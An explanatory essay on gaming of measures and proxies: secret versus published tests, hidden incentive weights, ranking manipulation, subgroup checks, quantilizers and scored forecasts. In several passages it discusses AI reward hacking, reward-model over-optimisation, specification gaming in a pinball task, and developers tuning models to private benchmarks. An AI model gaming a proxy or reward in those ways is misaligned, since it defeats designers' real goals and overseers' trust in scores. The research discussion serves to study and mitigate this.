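People can drill for a test only if they know roughly what will be on it, which is an argument for keeping its contents secret. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) uses an analogy with speeding drivers to show that secrecy can also backfire.

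Suppose a city has 100 miles of road, each police officer can patrol one mile, the fine is $50, and speeding is worth $10 a mile to a driver. If the city keeps the officers' locations secret, drivers obey the limit when

(officers / miles of road) × fine > value of speeding on one mile

With 10 officers at secret locations, the expected fine is $5 a mile, so everyone speeds everywhere. Announcing the locations would stop speeding on 10 miles. With 21 officers, the expected fine is $10.50, which is enough to stop speeding on all 100 miles if the locations stay secret. Announcing them would stop it on only 21.

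In a school, the miles are items of knowledge, the officers are exam questions, and the value of speeding is the effort a pupil saves by not learning an item. An earlier version of the paper, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), includes an example with 100 items and 10 questions, in which some items are harder to learn than others. Under its assumptions, if most items are hard, pupils learn an average of 2.5 items when the teacher announces the questions and 0.25 when any item may come up. If most are easy, they learn 7.5 items with an announcement and 9.75 without one. Critics of teaching to the test are therefore right that it reduces learning among pupils who would otherwise learn everything, but it may increase learning among those who would otherwise learn nothing. Lazear notes that young children often get the exact list of words for Friday's spelling test, while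 graduate students may be told only the general subject.

In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) tested unpredictable drink-driving checks in a randomised trial in Rajasthan, India. Some police stations kept their checkpoint at the best location, and others rotated it among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by a quarter, while fixed checkpoints made no significant difference. Lazear's model predicts some benefit even from a checkpoint that everyone knows about, but it treats each mile separately, whereas real drivers can learn where the police are and take another road.

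An evaluator can also publish the criteria and hide only their weights. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a worker with two tasks who knows which one is easier, while the employer does not. Suppose the worker has ten hours and produces 1.1 units an hour on the easier task and 1 on the other. If the employer pays $10 for every unit, the worker earns most by spending all ten hours on the easier task. Now suppose a coin toss decides which task earns $20 a unit and which earns nothing, and the worker learns the result only after doing the work. Ten hours on the easier task would earn $220 or nothing, an average of $110. Five hours on each would earn $110 or $100, an average of $105. A worker who dislikes risk will give up the extra $5 and do both tasks.

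The scheme fails with workers who don't mind risk. It also wastes money if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, or doesn't much need both. Even when it works, pay depends more on luck in a single measure, so the worker will want compensation. Ederer and colleagues nevertheless prove mathematically that hidden weights can beat any published set in some conditions, such as when the worker only slightly prefers one task. They did not test the scheme on real workers.

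Hidden criteria are also less fair. A hospital manager who loses a job over an unannounced criterion had no chance to prepare for it and can hardly contest the decision. The evaluator may also have its own interests. In Lazear's model, a tax office with few auditors makes more people honest by announcing what it will audit, but collects more money by keeping quiet and fining the cheats it catches. Manheim suggests limiting the evaluator's discretion by publishing the procedure in advance, such as a promise to draw the weights at random, or by giving the choice to an uninvolved party. A manager could then at least check that the evaluator had followed the procedure.

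Hidden measures also leak as people see who gets rewarded, so Manheim thinks they work best when the evaluator uses them once and then replaces them. In AI benchmarks, private questions prevent memorisation, but a developer who can enter many versions of a model and see each score will still learn which changes raise the score. Replacing the questions removes that advantage.

This approach limits the size of a test. First Proof has only ten research problems because such problems are scarce and take experts a long time to mark. A system that could solve 70% of such problems in the long run would get between four and nine out of ten about 96% of the time. The best system, which scored nine, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored seven, could therefore have equal ability. ForecastBench, run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, avoids the shortage by regularly asking AI models new questions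 about future events. Nobody can leak the answers because they do not exist yet, but the method can only test forecasting.

Lazear's condition suggests that secret tests work well for abilities that developers have strong reasons to build anyway. A published test with exact requirements may do more to make them take a safety precaution they would otherwise neglect, at least for whatever the test covers.

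### Several measures and several groups

Evaluators can also use more than one measure, which reduces the effect of luck. When the goal and the error in a measure have equal variances, each extra unit of the measure predicts a gain of half a unit in the goal. Averaging three such measures with independent errors cuts the error variance to a third and raises the predicted gain to three-quarters of a unit. Averaging does not help if all three measures contain the same error. Manheim gives the example of a school that tests more subjects when its pupils are cheating on the tests.

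*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes a mathematical case for combining several reward models in AI training. But Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that such combinations reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it, because the reward models shared some of their errors.

Adding measures can also protect work that a single target would lead people to neglect. Judging a school half on reading and half on arithmetic in effect gives art a weight of zero, and Manheim argues that even a crude measure, such as time spent in art classes, would reduce the pressure to drop art.

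People can still game a published set of measures one measure at a time. *U.S. News* ranked American law schools by a formula that gave 40% of the weight to reputation, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' success in finding work and 15% to resources. Ederer and colleagues report that some schools created jobs for their own graduates and cut the number of full-time students to raise their median test scores. Because the weights were published, a dean could work out which improvement would take the least effort. If each part is scored out of 100, ten extra points for employment add two points to the total, as much as five extra points for reputation, which might take years to earn.

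A publisher that reports its measures separately, without combining them, can't stop a newspaper from averaging them into a league table. If applicants then choose by rank, the rank becomes the target.

A single ranking can also reverse the true order. Suppose one group of pupils averages 80 in state A and 82 in state B, and a more disadvantaged group averages 60 in A and 62 in B. State B does better with both groups, but if the first group makes up 80% of pupils in A and 40% in B, A has the higher overall average, 76 to 70. Manheim cites real education rankings that changed in this way once researchers looked at each group separately.

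*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes a similar check for the proxies that internet companies use in experiments. A company may want to know whether a website change will keep customers for years, but decide after a few days based on clicks. More viewing time might be a good sign in new users but a sign of coming boredom in heavy users. PROXIMA counts how often the proxy in a subgroup moves in the opposite direction from the long-term outcome for everyone. This happened in 13% of cases in data from an advertising trial and 68% in data from a video app. Yet decisions based on the best proxy were right in all 50 simulated advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 simulated video experiments.

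A company that approved every change without measuring anything would have matched this success rate, because the long-term outcome favoured making the change in all 50 of the advertising experiments and in 29 of the video ones. PROXIMA also chose the same proxy as a simple correlation did. Its definition of failure can raise false alarms. If clicks and purchases both fall in one subgroup while purchases rise overall, PROXIMA counts the subgroup as a failure of the proxy, even though clicks correctly indicated the fall in purchases there. Checking subgroups is sensible, but these experiments could not show that it leads to better decisions.

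### Choosing at random from the best options

A designer who can't improve the proxy can still limit how hard a system optimises it. One way is to stop optimising early. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, proposed another, the *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might plausibly take, ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

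Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, and the proxy gives them values spread evenly from 0 to 100. These values are correct except that the top-ranked action also does 1,000 units of harm, which the proxy leaves out.

| How the system chooses | Chance of the harmful action | Average proxy value | Average hidden cost | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all actions | 0.1% | 50 | 1 | 49 |
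| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| The top action | 100% | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

Choosing from the top 10% makes each action at most ten times as likely as before, so the expected hidden harm is at most ten times as high. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful. The quantilizer therefore directly addresses the extremal mechanism, in which the proxy fails for the most unusual cases. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected proxy score. The designer still has to choose the fraction. The best one here is about 14%, but working that out requires knowing the size of the hidden harm.

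The protection weakens when a system makes many decisions. If it chooses from the top 10% six times in a row, a particular sequence of actions can become a million times as likely as it would be without this selection, and the sequence may cause harm even if no single action would. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers perform badly in repeated games.

They also depend on the base distribution. If people already take a harmful action 10% of the time and the proxy ranks it first, a system that picks from the top 10% will take it every time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows the same problem in an example with five possible outputs and a different method of limited optimisation. The average true reward started at 0.31. When the proxy overrated bad outputs that were rare, limited optimisation raised the true reward to 0.60, while stronger selection eventually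 drove it towards 0.10. When the proxy overrated an output that was already common, limited optimisation reduced the true reward to 0.04. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that reducing optimisation pressure cannot fix an unreliable reward. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), it is best not to optimise a proxy at all if it is always at odds with the goal.

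*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, with recordings of human players as the base distribution. In one, a pinball game, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than full optimisers in all three tasks. But they clearly beat imitation of the human players only in a task with a hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task in which Taylor's guarantee applied. The quantilizers had to learn from a limited number of recordings and could only approximate an ideal quantilizer. The results therefore support limiting optimisation, but give little reason to prefer a quantilizer to an AI system that copies people.

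### Forecasts that can be scored

The Doomsday Clock's keepers never make a claim that could be proved wrong. They could publish probabilities for questions with deadlines, such as whether any country will test a nuclear weapon before the end of 2027. After the deadline, anyone could calculate the forecast's Brier score (its squared error, so lower is better).

This rule rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a test is 20% and publishes a probability p. The score the forecaster should expect is

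0.2 × (1 − p)² + 0.8 × p² = 0.16 + (p − 0.2)²

An honest forecast of 20% has an expected score of 0.16, where lower is better. Publishing 50% to alarm people raises the score to 0.25, and publishing 0% to reassure them raises it to 0.20. A board that scored its forecasts over many questions would score worse if it exaggerated in either direction. This incentive to be honest disappears if only the winner of a contest gets a prize, because a forecaster may then have a better chance of winning by exaggerating. Probabilities also attract less attention than a clock, and people may treat a low one as a reason to do nothing.

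In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach on catastrophic risks with 169 people. Roughly half were experts on particular risks, and the rest were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

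By 2025 the institute could score some of the short-term questions. The two groups had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. The scores gave the forecasters useful feedback of a kind that a clock's keepers never receive. But people's accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to how much long-term risk they saw, so the scores could not show whether 1% or 6% was closer to the truth.

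More time would not help much. If one forecaster puts the risk of nuclear war at 0.1% a year and another at 1%, a year without one is almost equally likely on both views (99.9% and 99%), so it hardly favours either. Even the 81 years without nuclear war to 2026 would favour the lower figure by only about two to one. Questions about warning signs, such as weapons tests or broken treaties, come up often enough to score, but someone must then judge how closely those signs are related to war. The signs are also proxies, and Manheim notes that measures designed for a possible one-time event cannot be validated beforehand.

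Scoring forecasts of human extinction by the outcome encourages forecasters to say 0%, because that earns a perfect score if people survive, and nobody would be left to penalise it if they don't. For questions that it could not wait to resolve, the institute instead rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers. This gives participants a reason to think carefully about the arguments that others will find convincing, but it rewards them as much for anticipating a shared mistake as for anticipating a correct answer.
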